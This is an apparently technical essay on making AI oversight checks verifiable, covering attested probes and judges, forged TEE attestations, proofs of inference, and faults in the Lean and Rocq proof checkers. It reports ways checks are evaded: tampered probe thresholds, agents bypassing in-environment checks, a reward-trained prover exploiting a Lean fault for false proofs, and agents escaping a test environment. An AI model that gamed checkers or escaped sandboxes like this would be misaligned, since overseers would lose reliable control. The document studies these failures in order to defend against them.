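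1. As the protected environment starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. The hardware keeps a running value *m* and updates it for each component *c*, so that the new *m* is Hash(*m*, Hash(*c*)).
2. The company sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The hardware signs *m*, the nonce and a hash of the current case, using a key that never leaves the chip.
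4. The company checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, checks the nonce, and compares *m* with the published reference value for the approved software.

The hash of the case ties the record to one verdict. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), where *x* is the input and *r* is the output. For the probe, *x* would be the request and the proposed change, and *r* would be the score.

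The nonce stops the server from resending an old record. However, a draft standard, IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), points out that a new nonce forces the hardware to make a new signature but not to measure the software again. If an intruder changed the probe's threshold in memory after the server started, the next record could carry a fresh signature and still contain the correct measurement from before the change.

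Attestation also adds people to the trusted base. The manufacturer vouches for the signing keys, so anyone who can misuse its certificates can produce valid records for software that never ran. Whoever publishes the reference values decides which software counts as approved.

### What the record must cover

The record has to cover the coding agent's weights as well as the probe's, because the probe's weights fit the activations of one version of the agent. It also has to cover the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because a different tokenizer would give the agent different input. The software version belongs in the record too, since it determines which layer the probe reads and what happens when a score is missing. If the threshold is in a settings file outside the measured software, someone could raise it from 0.1 to 1 without changing the hash, and practically every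 code change would pass.

The table shows how far each item helps with the three questions about a verdict:

| Item in the record | Did the intended check run? | Did the machine compute it correctly? | Does it measure the right property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the coding agent | Part of the answer | No | No |
| Weights of the probe | Part of the answer | No | No |
| Tokenizer | Part of the answer | No | No |
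| Threshold | Part of the answer | No | No |
| Software version, including libraries and number format | Part of the answer | In part: others can repeat the computation, apart from rounding differences | No |
| Link that carries the activations | Part of the answer | In part: the probe can detect altered values | No |

The last column is the same in every row because a hash identifies a component but does not show whether it works correctly. A probe that never raises an alarm and a judge with a backdoor can both be hashed.

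In practice, it is easy to leave something out of the measurement. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, reports that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities when it audited WhatsApp's TEE-based design for private AI. Feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments can all change what a program does. If the software hashes the numbers in a weight file but not the order of the matrices they belong to, two different models can have the same hash. If it hashes the weights before compressing them to fewer bits, the hash doesn't cover the weights that run.

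The link is harder to cover because a large agent runs on several graphics chips, and each needs its own attestation. Birkholz and colleagues describe such machines as composite devices, in which one part collects the others' evidence and sends it on. NVIDIA's H100 chip has its own attestation key and can encrypt its connection to the main processor.

The company could avoid much of this by running the agent and the probe in the same protected environment. But a coding agent executes commands, and Jin and colleagues warn that an agent that can do this inside the environment might bypass the check. It would be safer to keep only the agent's model and the probe inside and run the agent's code on another machine.

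A valid record also doesn't show that every change went through the probe. The same server could run a second virtual machine with another copy of the agent and no probe. The database therefore has to reject any change that arrives without a valid record containing that change's hash. This gap matters even more when attestation is used to verify AI treaties. Gloria Z calculates that if a data centre with 10,000 chips hid 1% of its capacity, it could perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in one proposed treaty, in about 100 days.

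### Proof that a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues built the closest published equivalent of an attested probe. They consider a developer who offers an AI agent online and claims to filter its answers through a public guardrail, but may have skipped or altered it. Their program runs the guardrail inside a TEE, between the agent and the user, and keeps the agent's instructions secret. They tested it by changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the record or the answer shown to the user, and the check detected the change in all 210 trials.

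Running inside the TEE made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower. Producing a record took about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, mainly because the TEE needed much more memory.

One guardrail in the tests, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, ran on an outside service that the attested program called over the internet. The record therefore proves that the program requested a verdict from this service and handled the reply as its code prescribes, but it doesn't prove which weights produced the reply. The measurement didn't cover the learned component, which is the part that most needs to be identified. The speed and cost figures also don't include running a large model inside a TEE.

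The guardrail also caught only 54% of the unsafe texts in the test, and 41% of its alarms were false. Jin and colleagues state that their proof of a guardrail is not a proof of safety. They add that because users need the guardrail's code to compute the reference value, a malicious developer can study the same code to find harmful answers that pass. The database company has an advantage here because it wants evidence only for itself, so it can compute the reference value privately and keep the probe secret.

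### Audits of weights that stay secret

Attestation can't measure how good a judge is, but it can show that the judge a company tested is the one now grading its changes. This is the idea of Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*. They assume that the supplier won't reveal the model's weights and the auditor won't reveal the test questions. The protocol has three stages:

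1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the TEE, the supplier loads it into one that compresses it. A signed record links the hash of the compressed model to the hash of the original. Smaller models can skip this stage.
2. **Audit.** The supplier and the auditor each encrypt their files for a TEE whose software both have checked. The TEE runs the tests and publishes a single overall result, with a record that links it to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.
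3. **Use.** Another TEE loads the model only if its hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with a record that links the question, the answer, the model and the audit result.

The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. One benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on MMLU |
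|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Four cores without a TEE | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Eight cores without a TEE | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| Graphics chip, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper's introduction gives the cost of the TEE as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a graphics chip. According to the table, however, 21.7 is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the graphics chip's, and the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. Most of that difference comes from the lack of a graphics chip, since the TEE itself slowed the model by only about 10%. At 1.84 tokens per second, a judge would need almost two minutes to write 200 tokens. Schnabl and colleagues expect the extra cost to fall to as little as a factor of five on graphics chips that support TEEs.

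The record from the preparation stage proves that the compressed model was made from the original by the declared method, but the accuracy column shows that the compressed model answered fewer questions correctly. An audit of either model is therefore only approximate evidence about the other.

The participants also have to trust the hardware vendor, Amazon in this case. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware so that each party can choose which record to believe. This makes a false result harder to produce but makes secrets easier to steal, because one broken TEE is enough to leak the weights or the test questions.

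The database company could use the protocol to test its judge on faulty changes that its own agent once wrote, without showing them to the supplier. It could later confirm that every grade came from the same weights.

### Forged attestations

In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that undermined the signatures. Both require physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted signing keys from Intel machines whose security status was fully up to date, which let them sign records for software running without any protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for graphics chips while running the workload outside a TEE, and extracted secrets from AMD's equivalent technology. Someone with such a key could certify that the approved probe had given a change a score of 0.02 when no probe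 had run.

Intel and AMD regard physical attacks of this kind as out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither intended to issue mitigations. Intel has indicated that a software update can't repair the memory encryption in existing chips, so machines that use them will remain vulnerable.

Supporters of secure hardware reply that few people can get at a server in a well-run data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an employee of a company that builds on TEEs, cites the armed guards, biometric locks and cameras at Google's sites. An attacker there would have to install a device on a running machine unnoticed. One reader asked whether this meant that TEEs don't work and everyone should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author answered that current attestations don't cover secure custody of the machine, which the large cloud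 companies can provide. He conceded that a government could still compel a company to cooperate.

In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach explain that the records certify what is running but not where, and they compare two remedies. In Intel's, the data-centre operator signs a statement that a particular processor belongs to its fleet, and the auditor matches that statement with the processor's identity in the record. The other links the record to a second security chip under the operator's control and also checks the software that manages the virtual machines. Both depend on the accuracy of the operator's inventory. An endorsed machine that an insider took out of the building could keep producing valid records until the endorsement expired or the operator updated its list.

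How much the attacks matter therefore depends on who has physical access to the server. For a company that rents from a large cloud provider, attestation is still useful against remote intruders and administrators without physical access. If a stranger owns the machine, the attestation record is of little use without evidence of where the machine is.

Both prototypes used Amazon's Nitro, whose security already depends openly on its operator. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to keep out attackers with physical access, but according to the post on permissionless TEEs, Nitro doesn't encrypt memory. That leaves Amazon's guards and staff to protect against those attackers.

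### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Cryptography can establish that a model's answer was computed correctly without requiring trust in a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later. It then expresses the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers and attaches a proof that they all hold. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. If its cryptographic assumptions hold, the proof establishes that the committed weights processed the given input and that the arithmetic was right, which settles the first two questions about a verdict.

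Checking such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing it takes far longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons. Graphics chips are fastest with numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while proofs use numbers of 31 to about 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value, and these values take up much more space than the model.

Mathematical shortcuts reduce the work. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Wang (2025) treats the matrix entries as coefficients of polynomials and compares both sides of the equation at a random point, where they would almost certainly differ if the product were wrong. Doing this instead of encoding every multiplication reduces the number of constraints from around a billion to a few million. Wang used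 the method in a design for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and the proofs stay the same size however large the model is.

The speeds that Xia and colleagues collected vary widely. One system needs 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token. Another, from the vendor Attestable, handles the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 53 tokens per second on one H100 chip. That is about 20 times faster per token with a larger model, although the hardware and security settings differ. At Attestable's rate, a judge's 200-token answer would take about four seconds, an acceptable delay before an irreversible deletion.

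The probe's own few thousand multiplications are easy to prove, but the proof must also show that the activations are genuine, so it has to cover every layer of the coding agent up to the probe. Provers also convert a model's weights to whole numbers or a similar fixed format. The company would need to test the converted version, because that is the one the proof applies to.

### Checking a sample of the computation

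Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the calculation. The server commits to every activation it computed. The client picks a random output neuron *j* and asks for its activation and those of all the neurons that feed into it. It then checks whether

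*a*ⱼ = φ(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ)

where *w*ᵢⱼ are the weights of the agreed model and φ is the activation function. Next it picks one of those feeding neurons at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input.

Following a path works better than checking isolated neurons because the differences between two models appear mostly in the late layers, so a different model would usually pass a random check of an early layer. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama 2 7B, the test always detected a model that behaved very differently from the agreed one.

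This faster method guarantees less than a full proof, which covers every step. Its formal guarantee is only that the client can detect a substantially different model. Anchuri and colleagues also tried several other ways of cheating, and none evaded detection, but this evidence is experimental and not a proof. The method also isn't zero-knowledge, because the server reveals the values that the client checks.

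The difference between the two guarantees matters for a probe. Suppose the probe reads 4,000 activations and the server falsifies one of them but computes everything else honestly. A random path starting from the probe's score has a 1 in 4,000 chance of reaching the false value, so finding it with 95% probability would take about 12,000 paths. A substituted model is much easier to catch because it changes many values.

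Sampling works best when a client sends many requests and can punish cheating afterwards. If each request had a 10% chance of exposing a dishonest server, 30 requests would expose it with 96% probability. That would deter a supplier from secretly using a cheaper judge, but it would not undo damage done before the cheating was detected, such as the deletion of a customer's account.

If two servers run the same model and at least one is honest, getting the right answer takes less computation. When their outputs differ, the servers narrow down the disagreement in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the model's size, much as Srivastava and colleagues' auditors search for the first differing checkpoint.

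### Proofs of training

Similar proofs can cover training. In 2024 they were practical only for simple models, but Xia and colleagues now list a system that proves individual fine-tuning steps for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each proof takes about two to four minutes on one graphics chip, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours. Another system proves each step in 17 to 31 seconds on two to four chips.

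A proof of this kind shows that each update followed the declared procedure on the committed data, without revealing the data. A judge's supplier could use it to show that fine-tuning used only that procedure and data. Like replaying the training, the proof can't show whether the examples were labelled correctly.

A different type of proof certifies that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, regardless of how the model was trained. The computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of training steps. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, one system took 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers. A certified score is closer to what the buyer of a judge wants to know, but it is informative only if the auditor's inputs resemble the cases the judge will face.

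### Oversight without seeing the data

Some checks can't be written as equations because they consult a person or an experiment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) asked in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* whether such a check can convince an outsider without revealing confidential data. In one of their examples, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. A physician has to judge whether the records support this, and the employer should learn the conclusion but nothing else from the records.

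The claim is that there is a *w* such that *D*ᶠ(*x*, *w*) = 1, where *x* is the conclusion, *w* is the confidential records, *D* is the checking procedure and *f* is the oracle, an outside source that *D* consults.

Chiesa and colleagues proved that no method works for all such checks, even if the outsider can spend much longer than the procedure itself takes. Their argument uses a table of random zeros and ones, with *m* columns and 2ᵐ rows. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, and keeps secret which one. For large *m*, there is no such row about 37% of the time. A dishonest prover can then choose any row, pretend that it contains only zeros, and otherwise behave like an honest one. The outsider can catch the lie only by looking up an entry of that row in the real table. But when the prover is honest, knowing which row to look up means knowing the secret, so an outsider who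 can't be fooled must learn it.

The result also applies to debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. It doesn't rule out special methods for particular checks, because real medical questions have more structure than a table of random digits. It also doesn't apply to a learned judge with committed weights, because its whole calculation can be written as equations.

The obstacle disappears if the physician signs every question together with its answer. The AI system can then prove that it holds valid signatures on answers that support the conclusion, without revealing the questions. Chiesa and colleagues show that, if collision-resistant hash functions exist, this works for every check of this kind and the proofs are quick to verify. A hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash.

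The database company could use this to prove to a regulator that an employee had approved every deletion, without disclosing any customer's records. The employee who signs the approvals then becomes part of the trusted base, because the proofs would be equally valid if that employee approved deletions without reading them.

### What suppliers offer today

Little of this is available to customers of the large AI companies. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use, based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented in May 2026. Four of them bear on attestation and proofs:

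| Mechanism | Readiness | What the four companies offer |
|---|---|---|
| Attested inference in a TEE | Two to three years | Google and Amazon rent out TEEs, but none of the four offers attested answers through its model service |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Five to ten years | Nothing |
| A certificate for each answer, covering input, weights and TEE | Five to ten years | Nothing |
| Signed reasoning and tool calls | Deployable now | Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' output |

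The signatures in the last row let a provider recognise its own model's reasoning when a customer sends it back, but an outsider can't use them to verify which weights produced the reasoning.

Ansari attributes the delay in attested inference to product decisions rather than missing technology. Gloria Z supports this by pointing to products from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil, which already use attested TEEs to convince users that nobody else can read their conversations. An estimate of five to ten years for proofs of inference looks too long. Ansari considers their cost orders of magnitude too high for commercial use with the largest models, but the system that proves 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model suggests that this cost is falling quickly.

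The ratings measure technical readiness, not resistance to an adversary. Ansari found none of the 20 mechanisms adequate when a capable state runs the model itself.

If its coding agent has public weights, the database company could build an attested probe now by renting a TEE with a suitable graphics chip. Its judge is a model rented over the internet, and the company has only the supplier's word for which model is running. It could instead host a judge with public weights in a TEE and know exactly which model graded each change. But the open Llama model that Norman and colleagues tested was far worse than the best closed models at telling right answers from wrong, so the company would first have to check that the new judge wasn't much less accurate than the rented one.

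## Replacing learned checks with small, conventional checkers

Whether a judge is rented or hosted matters less if fewer verdicts depend on one. A short database query can show whether a change deletes accounts with unpaid invoices, and its result doesn't depend on training data. In mathematics, AI systems can also supply evidence for their own answers in a form that a small conventional program can check.

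### De Bruijn's criterion

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them by multiplying. The check is the same whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess.

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn applied this idea to proofs. In the late 1960s he developed Automath, a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer could check every step. A proof assistant meets what is now called de Bruijn's criterion if it writes out each proof in full and a separate program can check it, and that program is small enough for a sceptic to read or even rewrite from scratch. The software that finds the proof then stays outside the trusted base, even if it has billions of weights, because the checker rejects any faulty proof.

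In Lean, a proof assistant that many AI systems for mathematics use, the checker is the kernel. People and models write proofs with tactics, which are commands that search for steps or fill in routine ones. The tactics produce a complete record of the argument, and the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules, regardless of why anyone chose that step. One rule permits the step from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B".

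Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, attribute the strength of this arrangement to the logical form of the claim being checked. A single example can establish that a theorem has a proof, but no finite list of passed tests can establish that a program has no exploit, because that is a claim about every possible input. They also prove that a better model changes which candidates arrive first, but not which questions the checker can settle. If the checker accepts a candidate, the theorem has a proof, however poor the model is. If the model gives up, a proof may still exist. Missing a proof is the right kind of error for a verifier, because it leads to a refusal rather than a false acceptance.

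### What Comparator checks

The kernel alone is not enough if the author of a proof may be trying to cheat, because a Lean file can run programs while Lean compiles it. The organisation that develops Lean therefore maintains a stricter tool called Comparator. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use it to check AI systems' attempts at 68 open conjectures. It works as follows:

1. People supply a trusted file that states the conjecture. The AI system submits a file of its own with the proof.
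2. Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, which limits what a program hidden in the submission can change.
3. It checks that the submission proves exactly the trusted statement, and that every definition behind the statement is also unchanged.
4. It lists the axioms that the proof uses and permits only Lean's three standard ones. A placeholder for a missing proof counts as an axiom, so it fails here.
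5. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again and relies on nothing from the earlier compilation.

The model works in a separate environment, and only the text of its submission leaves it, so the model would gain nothing by altering its own copy of Lean. The fourth step also excludes a popular shortcut, in which Lean's compiler evaluates a claim and the kernel accepts the result. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that this shortcut brings the entire compiler into the trusted base, and that compiler faults have led to proofs of false statements.

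According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox remain trusted. Anyone who wants to use the result also relies on the meaning of the statement:

- **The kernel.** If it accepts a wrong step, it can accept a false theorem.
- **Comparator.** If it overlooked a changed definition, a proof of something trivial could pass as a proof of the conjecture.
- **The sandbox.** A program that escaped from it could change the verdict. Kang and Kim recount that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that the company had tested and validated.
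- **The theorem statement.** The kernel checks the formula, and people have to decide whether the formula expresses what they meant.

None of these is learned. Conventional methods of reading, testing and proving code apply to the first three. The fourth now requires most of the judgement.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five widely used collections of Lean problems in 13 versions, about 10,000 problems in all. Their tools raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the tools also proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem or a contradiction among its assumptions. Several of the versions are copies of one another, so these totals are not error rates.

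Some of the errors come from Lean's conventions. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Division by zero also gives 0. Suppose a team uses natural numbers to write a payment limit as *limit* − *spent* ≥ 0. If the limit is 100 and an agent has spent 250, Lean computes 100 − 250 = 0 and the condition holds, as it would for any other amount. The kernel would accept a correct proof that the agent never breaks this limit, even though the agent can overspend.

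A statement can also be true and relevant but weaker than it looks. Slides that Lean published in June 2026 describe how a general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a data compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing the compressed data returns the original. That is the most important property of such a library, but two programs that left the data unchanged would also have it, without compressing anything. The translated library also passed zlib's test suite, which is evidence, though not proof, about behavior the theorem doesn't cover.

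Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 statements from a public collection maintained by Google DeepMind. An automated pipeline drafted the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, reviewed each of them. Although a learned component helped write these 18 statements, their accuracy rests on review by a mathematician who knows the problems well. Such review is manageable for 18 statements of a few lines. When OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, many with Lean formalisations, Kang and Kim note that the catalogue listed the review status of its own formalisations as unchecked. A reader who wants to rely on one can let the kernel check the proof but still has to read the statement and its definitions.

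### Faults in the checkers

Checkers are programs, and they have had faults. In the first well-known case involving an AI system, the fault was outside the kernel. In 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, produced at least three "proofs" that relied on a fault in a search command. The command reported success although the kernel had never checked a finished theorem, and Lean did not show its usual warning about a missing proof. Lean's developers fixed the fault in version 4.20.0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that models trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. They also list the search command fault among the problems that Comparator does not solve. But Comparator, as Adamczewski and Bloom describe it, should reject these proofs, because it requires a theorem that passes the kernel and they produced none.

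Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a more recent fault outside the kernel. An error in a function that cuts pieces out of strings made Lean display check marks next to a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The firm found the error while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and the first test release of Lean 4.34.0 contains the fix.

Faults inside a kernel are more serious. A contradiction implies every statement, so anyone who gets one false theorem past the kernel can use it to prove anything. Researchers working with Claude found seven faults in the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. VulnCheck's advisory *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes a fault of this kind, which it credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding. The error was in the guard checker, the part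 of the kernel that ensures that recursive functions end. Without this check, someone could "prove" any statement with a function that returns the proof by calling itself. The function would never finish, but each step would look permissible. The faulty version overlooked calls between functions defined together, so it accepted some that never end. The error affected versions from 8.20 until 9.2.0, which Rocq (2026) dates to March 2026.

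*Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq* (Tan and Forster, 2025) helps explain why the guard checker is a weak spot. Christine Paulin-Mohring wrote the first version in the 1990s, and several others have since extended and repaired it. Like a learned component, it has no exact specification of what it should accept, so nobody can prove that it is correct.

The team behind the Rocq proof assistant, formerly called Coq, keeps a public list of critical faults since version 8.0, some of which remain unfixed. One unfixed fault is in the command that lists a proof's assumptions. According to VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking*, the command can fail to report that someone switched off one of the consistency checks. A separate program, coqchk, does reject the resulting file.

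Lean's kernel had its own series of faults in the summer of 2026. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 to repair one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator's users were not affected.

A fault in Lean's kernel led it to accept a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Ramana Kumar produced the "disproof" with AI assistance and published it on 25 July, and Kiran Gopinathan traced it to the kernel fault on 28 July (Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*). The team led by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, had a fix ready an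 hour after Gopinathan's report, and Lean dates the repaired version, 4.32.2, to the same day. De Moura later wrote an account of the case, and skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reproduces parts of it.

The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Lean's kernel failed to check certain unused parameters of nested data types. Nanoda did check them, but a different fault let it accept an expression in the proof. Nanoda's developers had corrected that fault a week before Gopinathan's report, so only an outdated copy accepted the proof. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the public report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both faults surfaced at about the same time because models had become good enough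 to find them. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying that this will keep happening.

On 10 August, Lean listed 12 changes to the kernel in version 4.33.0. Five of them repaired definite faults, including the two from July, and two of those five had left Comparator's users exposed. Version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, repaired three more faults, all found by Daniel Selsam at OpenAI with the company's internal models. According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 of 14 September, each of these three needs a deliberately constructed input.

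| Fixed in | Fault | What would still have rejected a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | The kernel allowed stray variables in one type of definition | Comparator |
| 4.32.2 | Unused parameters of nested data types escaped checking | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 4.33.0 | The kernel failed to recognise some types that could turn out to be propositions | nanoda |
| 4.33.0 | An error in the system that divides proofs into modules | Comparator |
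| 4.33.0 | A user's names could clash with the kernel's internal names | Comparator |
| 4.33.1 | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier queries | nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | A test for propositions answered "no" where it should have rejected the expression | Probably lean4lean, a third kernel; nanoda accepted the false proof |
| 4.33.1 | A memory counter could overflow and corrupt data | nanoda |

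The last row involves the Lean runtime, the software that manages memory for the kernel. In the same release, the developers began requiring a newer version of GMP, an external library for arithmetic with large numbers, because errors in older versions could in rare cases make Lean accept false results. The trusted base therefore includes more than the kernel's code, much as a small probe depends on all the layers beneath it.

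In August 2026, Lean's developers were still repairing kernel faults that could let a false proof past Comparator, so Adamczewski and Bloom's claim that "an accepted proof is a proof" is slightly too strong. Faults that only a contrived input can trigger pose little risk to people who write their own proofs. But a proof from an AI system trained to get proofs accepted is an untrusted input, so its users need both a current kernel and a current independent checker. The protection a second checker adds depends on how often it and the kernel fail together.

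### Why these faults could be repaired

Each fault in the table had a location, a fix and a test. An accepted proof of 0 = 1 shows that the checker has a fault, and nobody needs expert judgement or a labelled dataset to see that. The developers can shorten the proof to its essential steps, find the line of code that let them through, and add the missing check. The false proof then becomes a test for all later versions, and Lean 4.33.1 includes such a test for the proposition fault. It also contains a new check on certain rules that the kernel generates itself, which should stop undiscovered faults of the same type.

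Rerunning a checker after it has been fixed can also correct its old verdicts. Brossard advises organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs with the corrected kernel. This requires only computing time, and valid proofs should pass again.

Errors in a learned probe are harder to trace and fix than a bug in a small proof checker. David and colleagues' linear probe missed most malicious prompts from unfamiliar datasets, and no single weight is responsible for those errors. The team could add the missed prompts to the training data, but retraining adjusts all the weights at once, so the probe may catch those prompts and start missing others. Checking for new errors requires people to label more cases, and they may disagree about whether a prompt is malicious, whereas mathematicians agree that 0 = 1 is false.

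The difference is in how people can respond to errors. Lean's kernel may still have errors after repairs. No number of repairs can establish that the kernel never accepts a false theorem, because that is a claim about every possible input, just like "this program has no exploit". A proof about the kernel could establish it, but would need the kind of exact specification that Rocq's guard checker lacks.

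### Learned parts below the proof

A checked proof may still start from something that a network supplied, as in *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026). The task there is to assess how well a product matches the limitations listed in a patent claim, such as the parts of a memory module. A model divides the claim into limitations, extracts passages from the product's documentation and scores each match between 0 and 1. Lean then combines the scores into a coverage figure and certifies the calculation.

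Suppose a claim has four limitations of equal weight and the model scores them 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The coverage is 70%, ignoring the method's adjustments for limitations that depend on one another. If the model misread the last passage and the score should have been 0.9, the correct coverage is 87.5%, but Lean still certifies 70%. In court, one wrong score could reverse the conclusion, because a product normally infringes a claim only if it meets every limitation.

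Koomullil acknowledges this condition and compares the method to a verified calculator, whose user is still responsible for the numbers entered. The certified part is also small. Lean has checked the coverage calculation, but most of the theorems about the other uses are informal sketches, and the case study uses an invented patent claim. The method does separate two kinds of error. If a lawyer disputes the 70%, the argument can only be about the model's reading of the documents and the choice of formula, not the arithmetic.

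More ambitious proposals have the same dependence. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe a family of methods with three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that world model. They allow for world models and specifications that are learned from data, since nobody can write down by hand how a whole city or economy behaves. In that case, even if the verifier is a small conventional checker and its proof is flawless, what the proof means still depends on a learned world model and a learned specification. A learned specification raises the problems of specification networks on a larger scale, and a learned world model can be wrong about the rare events the proof is supposed to exclude.

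In engineering, people can often write both parts by hand. Vehicle is a language for specifying what a neural network must do, with a compiler that passes the specification to the tools that prove it. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) applies Vehicle to a car that a network steers along a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives.

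They divide the proof into two parts. A solver for neural networks shows that the network *f* has a property ψ, and a proof assistant shows that a car with any controller that has this property stays on the road:

ψ(*f*), and for every controller *h*, ψ(*h*) implies that the car stays on the road

Here ψ concerns only the network's inputs and output. If the newest sensor reading *x*₀ and the previous one *x*₁ are both at most 3.25 from the centre, the change in velocity must satisfy

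|*f*(*x*₀, *x*₁) + 2*x*₀ − *x*₁| < 1.25

The controller therefore has to stay close to −2*x*₀ + *x*₁. Substituting this into the equations for the car's motion cancels the old position, velocity and wind, leaving only the errors. The next position is off centre by at most 3, with 1 from the change in wind, 1.25 from the network's deviation and 3 × 0.25 from the two sensor readings, one of which counts twice. Sensor readings then stay within 3.25, the range in which the solver checked the network, so the same argument applies at every later step.

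The network is the model being overseen, so no learned component judges anything in this proof. But the trusted base is much larger than a kernel. It includes the solver, whose result enters the proof as a premise, and the compiler, which must give the solver and the proof assistant the same property in two languages. Before Vehicle, people joined such proofs on paper, which could also introduce mistakes. The base also includes the equations for the road and the wind. If real gusts changed the wind by 2 units instead of 1, the same sum would give 4, and the proof would still be valid but would not apply to the car.

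Daggitt and colleagues carried out the car proof in four proof assistants, and in Rocq they also verified a medical device with a neural controller. These examples work because people can measure distances, velocities and doses and put them into equations. A proof that the car stops for pedestrians would probably need a specification network again.

### Checks on actions

AI agents need permission to act more often than they need to prove a theorem. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee introduced proof-carrying code, which uses a proof to decide whether a program may run. The program's supplier attaches a proof that it obeys the receiver's rules, for instance that it never reads memory belonging to other programs. The receiver checks the proof before running the program, so it doesn't have to rely on the supplier or the supplier's compiler.

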